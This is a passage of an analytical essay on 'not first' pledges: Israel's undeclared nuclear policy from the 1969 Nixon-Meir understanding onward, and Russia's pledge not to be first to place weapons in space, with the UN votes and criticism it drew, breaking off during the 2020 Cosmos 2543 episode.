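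On 14 July David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Burr and Cohen (2014) published his memorandum in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*. On 19 July Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, considered something close to what Packard feared. He reasoned that the United States could not control Israel's programme, might not want to try, and might already be too late. The one thing it might achieve was persuading Israel to keep its weapons secret, which he thought would be enough because the international consequences would begin only when the public knew.

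Kissinger listed two objections to telling Israel this. The United States would be an accomplice, delivering Phantoms to a country it knew to be nuclear in return for a promise of silence. Israel could also let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without violating any pledge, as it later did.

Nixon approved a memorandum of guidance for talks with Rabin and cancelled the committee meeting where senior officials would have discussed the policy, according to the source notes in the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*. Kissinger told Richardson that the President was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage.

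### Three requests and three replies

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July, and Richardson read out a stern statement and made three requests. According to Ynet, American planners had expected Rabin to refuse at first to test how serious they were, and had planned to call him back five or six days later. But the White House did not support a quick second approach. When Richardson raised the matter again in late August, Rabin said it was a difficult subject for his government so close to an election. In a September memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger (1969) wrote that Rabin had "stonewalled" and expected the issue to go to the President's meeting with Meir.

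Rabin answered only after that meeting, first informally through Kissinger and then formally to Richardson on 15 October.

| American request, 29 July | Informal reply, reported 7 October | Formal reply, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Report the results of Israel's study of the NPT | The new government will consider the treaty | Nothing more to say until a new government forms |
| Give an assurance that "not introduce" means "not possess" | Israel will not become a nuclear power | Introduction means changing from a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country |
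| Give an assurance not to produce or deploy the Jericho missile | No deployment until at least 1972 | No operational deployment for at least three years |

At the October meeting Richardson politely called the replies responsive and succinct. Two days later he told Nixon that the reply on "introduction" was "not directly responsive to our request". He also noticed that a promise not to deploy missiles for three years in effect confirmed that Israel intended to deploy them eventually.

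Rabin told Richardson that his definition followed the language of the NPT. This did little to clarify his meaning, since the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons covers an untested bomb but its definition of a nuclear state does not. According to Cohen and Burr, Kissinger first recommended accepting Rabin's words as roughly equivalent to the ban, then in November compared them to the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Under the treaty's definition, which has a 1967 cut-off, Israel could never become a nuclear-weapon country, since even a public test in 1969 would have come too late.

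Kissinger asked Rabin how a nation could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own formulation. Kissinger still wanted an assurance on the record that Israel would remain a non-nuclear state, which would give the administration what he called a "rationale for standing down".

### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Meir met Nixon alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. Nixon later told the American ambassador in Israel that he had dictated a record of the conversation, but nobody has found it. When officials asked Kissinger for a copy, he wrote "have never seen" on their request. Meir would not discuss the meeting afterwards. The Washington Times (2009) reported that no single piece of paper describes the accord.

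The best evidence is what Kissinger wrote to Nixon in the following weeks. He recalled that the President had told Meir his main concern was that Israel "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and not begin a test programme. This is second-hand, since Kissinger had not been in the room, but he was writing to Nixon himself, who could easily have corrected him. Rabin also cited the conversation in February 1970, when he told Kissinger that in light of it Israel had no intention of signing the NPT.

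Cohen and Burr infer that Meir probably admitted, tacitly or openly, that Israel had the bomb. She had believed since the early 1960s that Israel should tell the Americans the truth, and Nixon said on television years later that he knew for certain Israel had the bomb. Neither fact shows that he learned it from her, and the State Department had already told him, a week before the meeting, that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb".

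NTI describes an exchange in which Israel vowed not to test or declare its weapons, and the United States agreed to end inspections and stop pressing Israel over the NPT. That fits how both governments behaved afterwards, although the surviving papers cannot prove so clear a bargain. Nixon's objection to a visible introduction of nuclear weapons is very close to Rabin's 1968 reading of the pledge. Nixon had accepted, at least in private, the interpretation that Warnke had rejected in his letter ten months earlier.

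### The end of the Dimona visits

American scientists made their last visit to Dimona in July 1969. They reported that Israel's restrictions had prevented a full examination, and the ambassador asked Meir for another visit without success. On earlier visits, according to NTI, the Israelis had kept the Americans on the first floor, shown them a mock-up of the control room and walled up the lifts to an underground plant for separating plutonium. Some of the Americans also blamed Washington, which they believed would not support a real inspection in which they could ask directly relevant questions.

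The White House later decided to end the visits, and Cohen and Burr found that it did not tell the officials who normally arranged them. In June 1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule one. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, recalled that Kissinger had kept the proposal off the relevant committee's agenda for fear of being outvoted.

After the understanding with Meir, the visits could only cause trouble. If the scientists found a weapons plant, officials would have to act on something the President preferred to keep private. Finding nothing would mean certifying as peaceful a programme that the White House had good reason to think was producing bombs. In July, Rabin was still citing the visits as a reassurance that no other American ally offered.

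### "At face value"

In 1970 *The New York Times* published an assessment of Israel's nuclear capability. The State Department's spokesman responded that Israel had often said it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons and that "we take that pledge at face value", JTA reported. Israel's embassy added that Israel was not then a nuclear country. The denial was true under the definition Rabin had given Richardson, regardless of what Israel had in storage.

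The year before, the State Department had warned the President that Israel might well have a bomb. Taking the pledge at face value was therefore a matter of policy, and the department kept to that policy even in secret. When a congressman asked in 1975 what it knew, the CIA was ready to say that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. State Department officials wanted a much vaguer answer, because a leaked admission "would have the effect of fact".

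Israel also kept its side of the understanding, even under the severe strain of the October 1973 war. In the worst days after Egypt and Syria attacked, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly proposed demonstrating Israel's nuclear capability. Meir refused because, according to NTI, she did not believe the country's survival was at stake.

### The flash of September 1979

At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. An atmospheric nuclear explosion produces this pattern because its shock wave overtakes and briefly hides the first fireball. In October, a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). A National Security Council report that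 month expressed high confidence that one had occurred.

President Carter's White House appointed a second panel, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which concluded in 1980 that a nuclear test was unlikely. The satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent readings of the second pulse's strength. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), the panel thought it more probable that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) show significant disagreement with this conclusion.

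Later work favours a nuclear test as the explanation. Wright and De Geer concluded that a meteoroid is much less likely than the panel assumed, and that the mismatch between the sensors is consistent with the abnormal behaviour of an ageing satellite. Their companion article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), added evidence from underwater sound and from radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. The iodine matters most because a meteoroid striking a satellite would not leave any.

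The case against Israel in particular is weaker. An American intelligence study of December 1979 assumed that the flash was nuclear and considered whether it came from a test by South Africa, Israel, India, Pakistan or the Soviet Union, or from a joint South African and Israeli test. Cohen has pointed to a possible Israeli motive, since a country developing a two-stage thermonuclear weapon normally has to test the first stage. In February 1980 the American network CBS reported that the test was Israeli. Ynet's *Carter administration covered up clandestine Israeli nuclear test* says that the CBS correspondent, Dan Raviv, filed the story from Rome to avoid Israeli censorship, and that the defence minister withdrew his press credentials. The withdrawal doesn't show that the story was right, because the government would have disliked it either way. On the public evidence, a nuclear test seems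 more likely than not, and Israel is the leading suspect, though there is nothing close to proof.

If Israel did test a weapon, it may have broken its pledge, even though the device would have exploded thousands of kilometres from the Middle East. Rabin had told Warnke that a device became a nuclear weapon once its owner had tested it, without specifying where. By that definition, any devices of the same design in Israel would have become nuclear weapons in the region, and the pledge would have been broken unless introduction also required an announcement. Cohen has written that a full-yield test was what traditionally moved a country across the nuclear threshold. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, called this reasoning tortured, noting that India, Pakistan and North Korea have all carried out tests at less than full yield. Regardless of the pledge, an explosion in the atmosphere would have broken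 the 1963 treaty banning such tests, to which Israel is a party.

In practice, only Washington's finding would have mattered much to Israel. Six months earlier Carter had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt, and he had no reason to welcome proof of an Israeli test. Ruina's panel may have reached its conclusion honestly, and the sensor mismatch was real. But the pledge left whoever might have to respond to judge acts such as a secret low-yield test far from home.

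### Vanunu and Peres

On 5 October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published the account of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked at Dimona for about ten years. He had brought out 58 photographs, including some of a full-scale model of a hydrogen bomb and of the sealed boxes in which workers shaped plutonium. He also confirmed the existence of the underground plutonium plant that the American visitors had never seen. The newspaper said that Israel had produced up to 200 weapons.

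Shimon Peres, who had given Kennedy the formula in 1963, was now prime minister. He told the cabinet that same day, "We will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the area", and the Foreign Ministry issued an identical statement. No minister commented and no further discussion followed, according to JTA's report *Peres: Israel Adheres to Policy* (1986).

Israel's pledge survived Vanunu's disclosures, although his evidence contradicted it by any ordinary meaning of "introduce", because the disclosures did not come from the Israeli government. Foreign governments could accept his photographs as genuine and still say that Israel had declared nothing, and few wanted to make an issue of it. NTI thinks the affair even strengthened Israel's position by making its deterrent more credible. Kissinger had described much the same result in July 1969, although he expected the hints to come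 from Israel itself.

Israeli leaders have since come closer than Vanunu could to announcing that Israel has nuclear weapons. Speaking to German television in December 2006, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert named Israel alongside America, France and Russia while discussing countries with nuclear weapons. His office denied that he had admitted anything.

### Ministers' remarks and the pledge today

In November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, an interviewer asked Heritage Minister Amihai Eliyahu whether Israel should drop a nuclear bomb there, and he said that this was one option. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the remark had no basis in reality and suspended him from cabinet meetings. The remark counts for very little as a declaration of Israeli policy, since Eliyahu had no part in running the war and then called the comment metaphorical. Still, a serving minister had talked about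 using a weapon that his government will not say it has, and the government disciplined him and left its policy unchanged.

In 2011 Netanyahu gave CNN the standard formula, naming "the Middle East" as the area it covered. The policy behind it has survived two wars with Iran, one in June 2025 and one that began in February 2026. In July 2026 O'Connor (2026) reported in *Israel, the only Middle East nuclear weapons power, fears US-Saudi deal* that Israel had still never publicly confirmed or denied having a nuclear arsenal.

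Some Israeli and American strategists want more openness. Beres (2026), in *Narratives of an Israel-Iran nuclear confrontation*, argues that Iran's missiles and drones could lead Israel to make measured nuclear threats even if Iran never gets a bomb. An explicit threat would be hard to reconcile with the pledge, because Israel would be announcing that it has nuclear weapons, and would be the first to do so if Iran had none.

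### What the pledge restrained

Israel has never openly tested a nuclear weapon or officially declared that it has one. It has avoided explicit nuclear threats but has made veiled ones. During the Gulf War of 1991, when Israel feared an Iraqi chemical attack, Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir warned that anyone who struck Israel would be "struck hard and in the most severe way" and spoke of a very strong deterrent, without saying what it was.

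Avoiding tests was probably a real military disadvantage for Israel. If the 1979 flash was not an Israeli test, Israel has had to rely on untested designs, perhaps including a thermonuclear one. Rabin had told Warnke that no army could rely on an untried weapon. Israel signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 but has not ratified it.

The most specific promise of 1969 concerned missiles, and Israel seems to have kept it. Rabin said Israel would not deploy them for at least three years, and analysts date the first nuclear-capable missile to about 1973. But Rabin had attributed the delay partly to a French arms embargo, so Israel may have given up nothing by waiting.

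The pledge did not stop Israel from building an arsenal. News reports in 1975 said that American intelligence analysts believed it had more than ten weapons. After Vanunu's disclosures, some experts estimated between 100 and 200. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Israel had about 90 warheads at the start of 2025. The lower number probably reflects a different way of estimating, since nobody has reported that Israel dismantled half its stockpile. Israel has also added ways to deliver the weapons. It has land-based missiles and aircraft, and analysts widely assume that its German-built submarines can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

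### Did opacity help?

Supporters of opacity make the argument implicit in Warnke's 1968 memorandum and add that an Arab government facing a declared bomb would have to answer to its own public. The 1969 American study gives this argument some support. Its drafters expected that if nuclear weapons appeared in Israel, the Arab states would probably abandon the NPT and announce their own nuclear programmes. They thought the Soviet Union would most likely respond with more conventional arms, vague assurances and an announcement that it had aimed some of its missiles at Israel. They also observed that Israel's denials had so far limited the damage to the NPT outside the region.

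The Arab states did not abandon the treaty. Egypt ratified it in 1981, and every Arab state is now a party. Opacity may have kept them in, but they may also have been unable to build a bomb anyway. The same study estimated that they would need at least ten years even with major outside help, and it judged the Soviet Union very unlikely to supply weapons. Egypt had also made peace with Israel two years before it ratified.

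Iraq is the main case on the other side. It was a party to the NPT, and it pursued a bomb although Israel had declared nothing. Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and within months Iraq had secretly revived the programme on a larger scale. Iraq had other enemies, notably Iran, so Israel's arsenal can't be the whole explanation. But the case supports Salt, who argues that the states around Israel would never accept living under its deterrent, and that one of them would sooner or later seek a deterrent of its own. Governments plan on what their intelligence services believe, and Arab governments had believed in Israel's programme since the 1960s. Opacity had some value because it could spare them public embarrassment, but it could not remove the threat.

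Rabin had once doubted that a secret bomb would deter anyone. In November 1968 he told the Americans that "there must be public acknowledgment", since nuclear weapons were meant to deter, not to be used. The war of 1973 does not necessarily prove him right, because Egypt and Syria were fighting to recover land that Israel had occupied, and the American study had predicted that even an acknowledged arsenal would not prevent limited attacks.

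Cohen makes the case against opacity, most directly in his article with Burr. Part of his case is about democracy, because Israeli citizens cannot properly debate or supervise a policy whose subject their government will not acknowledge. Israel imprisoned Vanunu for eighteen years, and the cabinet that heard Peres in October 1986 did not discuss what he said. Every nuclear state keeps details of its warheads secret, as defenders of opacity could point out, but other democracies with nuclear weapons at least admit to having them, so their parliaments can argue about what the weapons cost and what they are for.

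The rest of Cohen's case concerns non-proliferation. Cohen and Burr argue that the arrangement exposes the United States to charges of double standards, and that nobody can properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East while the region's only nuclear arsenal is officially unacknowledged. They wanted Israel to tell the truth and the two governments to replace the 1969 understanding with a new one. The charge of double standards is hard to answer. The point about a nuclear-free zone is weaker, because the two sides have been deadlocked for decades over what must come first. Israel insists on regional peace first, while the Arab states say there can be no peace until Israel gives up the right to nuclear weapons. An Israeli admission would not settle that dispute, and it might bring on the reactions the Americans feared in 1969.

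Opacity probably reduced the pressure on Arab governments in the 1970s, when a declared bomb would have been a new humiliation soon after the defeat of 1967. This benefit must have shrunk as the secret became common knowledge, while the drawbacks that Cohen describes have lasted. Abandoning the policy now could still do harm. O'Connor reports Israeli fears that American investment in Saudi Arabia's civilian nuclear programme could lead to a Saudi weapon, and an Israeli declaration would give Saudi Arabia an excuse to build one.

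### The pledge and American protection

Israel's pledge might have meant little without American support. American officials gave Israel diplomatic cover at NPT review conferences and kept supplying arms and money. By Salt's figures, aid rose from $634 million in 1971 to $2.6 billion in 1974, mostly because of the 1973 war. Little of this support seems to have depended on what Israel said about "introducing" weapons. Johnson had refused to attach nuclear conditions to the Phantom sale, and seven months before he met Meir, Nixon had ruled out pressing any country over the NPT.

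The pledge nevertheless made the protection easier to give, because a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Israel needed a statement it could point to. The State Department's spokesman cited the pledge in 1970, and Kissinger put it on file as an assurance. It also mattered in law from 1977, when Congress required sanctions against any further country that exploded a nuclear device. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan in 1998. A proven Israeli test would have made it much harder for a president to keep overlooking Israel's nuclear program.

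American protection probably explains more of the restraint than the pledge does. Eshkol ruled out a test in the 1960s for his own reasons, and Meir's decision in 1973 depended on whether Israel would survive. In 1969, however, Israel made a promise to the one government it could not risk angering, and it knew fairly precisely which acts would do so. The public formula never specified those acts. No president has publicly invoked Warnke's definition on the question of possession.

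## Russia's pledge not to place weapons in space first: its text and its critics

Israel never publicly defined the act it had renounced, or the act by a rival that would release it from its pledge. The Soviet Union's first such pledge about space was somewhat clearer. On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told nine visiting American senators that his country would not be the first to put "any types of anti-satellite weapons" into space. He described this as a moratorium on such launches that would last as long as other states, "including the United States", also refrained from them. The senators' report on the trip, *Dangerous Stalemate*, includes his full statement.

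### What Andropov promised

Andropov made clear that the promise would end when any other state placed a weapon in space, but he didn't explain what it meant to "place" one. The definition mattered because the two countries' weapons worked differently. The Soviet interceptor went into orbit, approached its target and exploded beside it. The American weapon, which was about to have its first test, was a homing device that an F-15 fighter would launch straight at a satellite. It would pass through space without going into orbit, so the planned test would end the Soviet promise only if passing through space counted as placement.

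The Soviet Union had tested interceptors in orbit between 1968 and 1982. It had already been first in the ordinary sense of the word, so Andropov was in effect promising to stop. Western military experts quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed* thought that he had timed the promise to coincide with the American test, and that Moscow feared it could not match American technology.

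The senators were sceptical for the same reason. They pointed out that the Soviet Union was ahead in anti-satellite weapons, and said that its moratorium "could mean very little other than a desire to forestall the now-planned tests". They compared it to the Soviet offer of a moratorium on medium-range missiles in Europe, which came after the Soviet Union had deployed 351 of its own. They thought the promise would matter only if serious negotiations to eliminate anti-satellite weapons followed.

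Andropov had said he was ready for that, and the next day the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent a draft treaty to the United Nations. Under the Soviet Union's *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1983), parties would destroy their anti-satellite systems and create no new ones. Each would monitor the others with its own satellites and sensors, and a committee of the parties would meet if any of them asked. The proposed ban was unconditional and applied to everyone, and the word "first" does not appear in the draft's obligations. Andropov's conditional promise covered the time until such a ban existed. Russia has paired a treaty proposal with a stopgap ever since.

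The United States continued its programme, and in September 1985 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from an F-15. Yet Russia's ambassador Leonid Skotnikov said in 2004 that his country remained committed to the 1983 promise "up to the present day". Either Moscow did not count a missile that only passes through space as a weapon placed there, or it had chosen to treat its promise as still in force despite the test.

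### The wider pledge of 2004

Skotnikov recalled the 1983 promise and extended it from anti-satellite weapons to "any weapons". In the text published by the Acronym Institute, the new pledge comes after the old one and begins with "Moreover". He also called on all nations with space capabilities to make the same pledge. He did not repeat Andropov's explanation of what would end the promise, which made it less clear when the new pledge would lapse.

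In Geneva four months later, he argued that if other spacefaring nations made similar statements, together they could form a kind of "safety net", according to UN Geneva. The idea is sensible in principle, but it depends on those nations making such statements, and so far they have not.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It also forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon on the Moon and other celestial bodies. But it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. A state can station a laser there, or an interceptor that destroys missiles by hitting them, without breaking Article IV.

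Even the nuclear ban depends on the meaning of "place in orbit". In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a nuclear weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. He said it would not violate the treaty.

In an early joint paper, Russia and China proposed extending Article IV's ban to "any kinds of weapons" so that it would cover conventional weapons too. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the paper's main obligations.

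Russia's pledge therefore adds no restriction on nuclear weapons. If another country put one in orbit, the pledge would lapse, but the treaty would still forbid Russia to do the same. The pledge adds a restriction only on conventional weapons, which Article IV allows in orbit and which Russia could therefore lawfully place there second.

### How the draft treaty defines a weapon

The best guide to what Russia means by a weapon is the draft treaty it wrote with China, which exists in two versions.

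The 2008 version defines a weapon in outer space as any device placed there, based on any physical principle, that was "specially produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt objects in space, on the Earth or in the air. The definition also covers devices meant to harm people or the parts of the natural world they depend on. It sets the start of outer space at about 100 kilometres above sea level.

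The 2014 version removes the word "specially", which might have excused a satellite with a civilian job and a second, hidden one. It also covers components as well as whole objects, so a weapon attached to an ordinary communications satellite counts. The 100-kilometre boundary is gone too, but this change matters less because a device still has to travel at least part of an orbit, or stay in space, to count as placed there.

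This definition is broad. It covers weapons based on any physical principle, including lasers and microwave weapons as well as projectiles. It also covers disruption, so it includes a satellite built to jam other satellites. It has no exception for defence, and it would also cover the partial-orbit weapon that McNamara described.

The draft's definition of a weapon in outer space excludes weapons that stay on the ground until they are used. A missile that flies directly at a satellite never enters orbit, so it is not covered, and neither is a laser or jammer on the Earth's surface. The draft forbids the use of force against other parties' satellites, but a country could still build such missiles, stockpile them and test them on its own satellites. The Soviet draft of 1983 was much stricter on these points.

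| Weapon | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Soviet draft, 1983 | Russian-Chinese draft, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Missile interceptor or laser weapon in orbit | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Repair satellite that could ram another | Allowed | Allowed, but not for ramming other states' satellites | Allowed, but not for ramming other parties' satellites |
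| Anti-satellite missile on the ground | Allowed | Forbidden, and owners must destroy existing ones | Allowed, but not for use against other parties' satellites |

The second and fourth rows explain much of the American hostility to the later draft. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence programme, and the draft would forbid them. Russia and China have both tested ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which the draft would let them keep. The draft has real merits as a way of closing the 1967 gap, but it would restrict the United States more than its sponsors, Russia and China.

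Russia has not attached either definition to its pledge. A government that wanted to hold Russia to its word could reasonably cite the 2014 draft treaty as Russia's own understanding of "weapon" and "placed". Russia could answer that an unsigned draft doesn't govern a separate political statement.

### The resolution of December 2025

On 2 December 2014, the UN General Assembly first endorsed the idea of pledging not to be the first to place weapons in space. *Transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space activities*, a companion text from the same session, dates the policy to 2004. The Assembly adopted the twelfth resolution in the series, 80/20, on 1 December 2025.

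The central paragraph of the General Assembly resolution encourages all states, especially spacefaring ones, to "consider the possibility of upholding, as appropriate," a pledge like Russia's. The request is so weak that a government could consider the pledge, reject it and still have done everything the Assembly asked.

The text does not define "weapon" or "placement", provides no way to check whether anyone has put a weapon in orbit, and makes no provision for what happens once somebody has. States that make the pledge do not have to report on their satellites. The only follow-up is that the subject returns to the Assembly's agenda the next year.

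The UN General Assembly's wording has become slightly more supportive since 2014, though its request has hardly changed. In 2014 the Assembly noted the importance of states' not-first statements. It now stresses their importance and has added a paragraph supporting efforts at "globalizing" the initiative.

Both texts also urge an early start to work based on the Russian-Chinese draft treaty. This makes the votes harder to interpret, because a government that liked the pledge but not the draft treaty would have to accept or reject them together.

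### Who has made the pledge

A footnote to the resolution lists the states that have made the pledge, of which there were 11 in 2014 and 37 in 2025. The later list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Viet Nam, along with many countries with little or no space programme. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Russia was the only country on the list that had put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket. The pledge restricts the others very little at present, because they could not place a weapon in space without help.

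China is not on the list and seems never to have made the pledge, although the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) names it as a sponsor of the draft. Twelve of the other 32 sponsors are not on the list either. Speaking to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, on 3 November 2025, China's representative asked every country to support the draft but did not mention any pledge by China, according to a United Nations transcript.

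One possible reason, the representative said, is that China regards a binding treaty as the most fundamental and effective approach. That does not explain why China could not seek a treaty and also make the pledge, as Russia has. China may prefer to keep its options open. In October its ambassador had complained about American plans for weapons in orbit under Golden Dome (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*). A government that expects its rival to go first gives up little by promising to wait, but it also gains little, and it would later have to argue about whether the rival had really gone first. China's absence leaves a large gap in Skotnikov's safety net.

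Argentina has been on the list since 2014 but abstained on the resolution in 2025. The footnote shows only that a government once made a statement, and its successors may no longer feel bound by it.

### The votes

| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 126 | 4 | 46 |
| 2015 | 129 | 4 | 46 |
| 2024 | 129 | 53 | 7 |
| 2025 | 123 | 52 | 5 |

Support for the resolution has barely changed in eleven years, but nearly all the countries that used to abstain now vote against it. Only Israel, Ukraine, the United States and Georgia opposed it in the 2014 committee vote, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Committee Approves Drafts on No First Placement of Arms*. In 2025 all 27 members of the European Union opposed it, as did Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,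 Decisions of Its First Committee* lists five abstentions that year: Argentina, Côte d'Ivoire, Panama, Papua New Guinea and Switzerland.

In its 2025 statement, the European Union did not explain the change and described its position as known for many years and unchanged. Its arguments had not changed, as it had complained about the missing definition in much the same terms in 2018. But the text was no better defined when the EU's members were abstaining, so the wording cannot be the whole reason for the change.

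Russia's conduct probably explains more. Because the pledge is vague, accepting it requires trust in Russia, and European governments had much less of that by 2025. The European statement cites the continued testing of anti-satellite weapons and Russia's "repeated threats" to target commercial satellites. Switzerland, which still abstains, said that anti-satellite tests by the resolution's promoter had reinforced its reservations. France, Britain and the United States said that Russia's actions did not match its rhetoric, and referred to its possible plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The early opposition of Ukraine and Georgia also fits this explanation, since both had already lost control of territory to Russia or to forces it backed.

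By then, opponents of Russia's resolution also had an alternative to support. Britain had started a rival process on responsible behaviour in space, which the European Union calls the most pragmatic and immediate way forward. In 2025 the committee voted 165 to 7 for Britain's proposal to keep the subject on its agenda. Russia and China voted against it.

A smaller dispute was over a phrase China had proposed, "community of a shared future for humankind", which is absent from the 2014 text. The committee kept the paragraph containing it by 110 votes to 50, with 7 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, Britain, France and India as the countries that asked for votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. The phrase can't explain much of the opposition, because India voted against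 the paragraph but then for the resolution, which it called a useful initial step.

### Definitions

Russia's representative spoke for the resolution the day before the vote but did not answer its critics point by point. Russia's replies have to be drawn from its draft treaties and general statements, which answer some criticisms more completely than others.

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said that the draft treaty "fails to define what a weapon in outer space actually is" and that the pledge had the same problem (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). But both versions of the draft do contain a definition, so the three governments presumably meant that it does not work. There is a good case for that, because the definition depends on why a satellite was built. A spacecraft with a robotic arm can remove debris or disable another satellite,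 and the arm looks the same in either case.

American officials have also argued that no definition could work. In 2007 their representative told the committee that long experience had shown the futility of trying to define a space weapon. He said that any object in orbit could be one if someone deliberately put it on a collision course, according to the United Nations' *Several Speakers, Including China, Russian Federation, Warn Placement Of Weapons*. If the officials are right, they have a strong argument against the whole approach, but little reason to reproach Russia for failing to supply a better definition. The European Union, which also thinks that almost any object could be a weapon, is more consistent. It concludes that states should start by agreeing on how to behave.

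Russia in effect replies that definitions belong in a treaty and that the pledge is only a stopgap. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that only legally binding rules can keep space free of weapons. This would be a better answer if the stopgap had been brief, but more than twenty years have passed since Skotnikov's declaration. At any time, Russia could have announced without anyone's agreement that its pledge uses the definition in its own draft treaty.

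Supporters of a treaty can raise the same objection against their critics. Pakistan, which has made the pledge, argued that "responsible" behaviour is also open to political interpretation unless states agree on criteria that they can verify. This is a fair criticism of the broad European approach, but it applies much less to a narrow rule about a visible act, such as a promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests.

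### Verification

The same three governments objected that neither the draft treaty nor the pledge has a reliable way to confirm that states are complying. Russia and China have left verification for the treaty to a later protocol. The 1983 Soviet draft relied on each country's own means of observation, as the pledge does in practice.

One could defend Russia's pledge by arguing that a rule can be worth having even if it is hard to check. The United States accepts the Outer Space Treaty's ban on orbiting nuclear weapons, though that treaty also gives its parties no right to inspect what is in orbit. It does let them visit each other's installations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis.

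The comparison is limited because everyone agrees that a nuclear warhead is a weapon, so finding one would settle the matter. Under the Russian-Chinese definition, an inspector who had examined every part of a satellite might still need to know what its designers intended to decide whether it was a weapon. Inspections before launch would help with obvious cases, such as an interceptor or a powerful laser. But they would also expose military secrets, so there is good reason to doubt that either Russia or the United States would accept them.

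### Weapons on the ground

New Zealand, which voted against the resolution, said that it fails to address the growing threat from Earth, including anti-satellite missiles. The European Union made the same criticism of Russia's companion resolution on further measures in space, and both criticisms describe the texts accurately.

Russia can reply that its proposed treaty would also outlaw the threat or use of force against satellites, wherever the attack came from, an aim its representative repeated in November 2025. But a government that kept its anti-satellite weapons could still break such a ban, and the pledge does not prohibit even their use. In 1983 Moscow proposed destroying these weapons, so it can hardly maintain that they are too difficult to include.

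A better argument for dealing with orbit separately is that it is usually easier to ban weapons that nobody has yet than to take away weapons that countries already have. Several countries have missiles on the ground, but none is known to have kept conventional weapons in orbit for long periods. This argument depends on orbit still being free of weapons, which became much harder to assume in September 2026, when the United States said it had weapons there.

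### The licence to be second

New Zealand also objected to the word "first", saying that the resolution's narrow focus "risks implying tacit approval for second and subsequent placements". Mexico and Costa Rica had the same worry but voted in favour. Mexico said that no one should take its support as accepting a supposed right to place weapons in space if other states did so first. Costa Rica called such weapons unacceptable in any circumstances, whether the placement was the first, second or third.

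The pledge permits nothing new, because Russia was free to put conventional weapons in orbit before 2004 and a promise not to go first can only have reduced that freedom. The objection is more persuasive against the resolution. When a large majority of governments endorse a rule against being first, a state that goes second can say that it has respected the rule. It would have no such excuse if they had endorsed a rule against putting any weapons in orbit.

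Russia's best reply is again that it wants a treaty banning weapons in space for everyone, with no exception for those who go second, though it has kept the word "first" in its own pledge. Cuba, which has also made the pledge, gave a simpler reply. Its representative supported the policy of no first placement and added that Cuba did not support "any placement of weapons in that milieu under any circumstances". Any other government that has made the pledge could say the same, which would remove the objection as far as that government was concerned.

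## Russia's pledge under accusation, 2020 to 2026

All these arguments assume that orbit was still free of weapons. American officials had disputed that since 2020 and blamed Russia. In September 2026 one of them announced that the United States had weapons in orbit too, which on a plain reading released Russia from its promise. Russia still repeats the promise.

### The object released in July 2020

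On 15 July 2020 the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 released a small object at high speed near another Russian satellite. The object hit nothing, but eight days later US Space Command announced that Russia had carried out a non-destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon in orbit. The head of Britain's military space directorate agreed that the object had the characteristics of a weapon. American officials already distrusted Cosmos 2543 because, early that year, it and the satellite that had carried it into orbit had manoeuvred close to a US government satellite.

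Russia's defence ministry described Cosmos 2543 as an inspector built to examine Russian satellites at close range. The foreign ministry said the test had not endangered other spacecraft or violated international law. It was probably right about the law, since the Outer Space Treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit and the pledge is not legally binding. But the legal defence did not address the accusation relevant to the pledge, that Russia had put a weapon in space.

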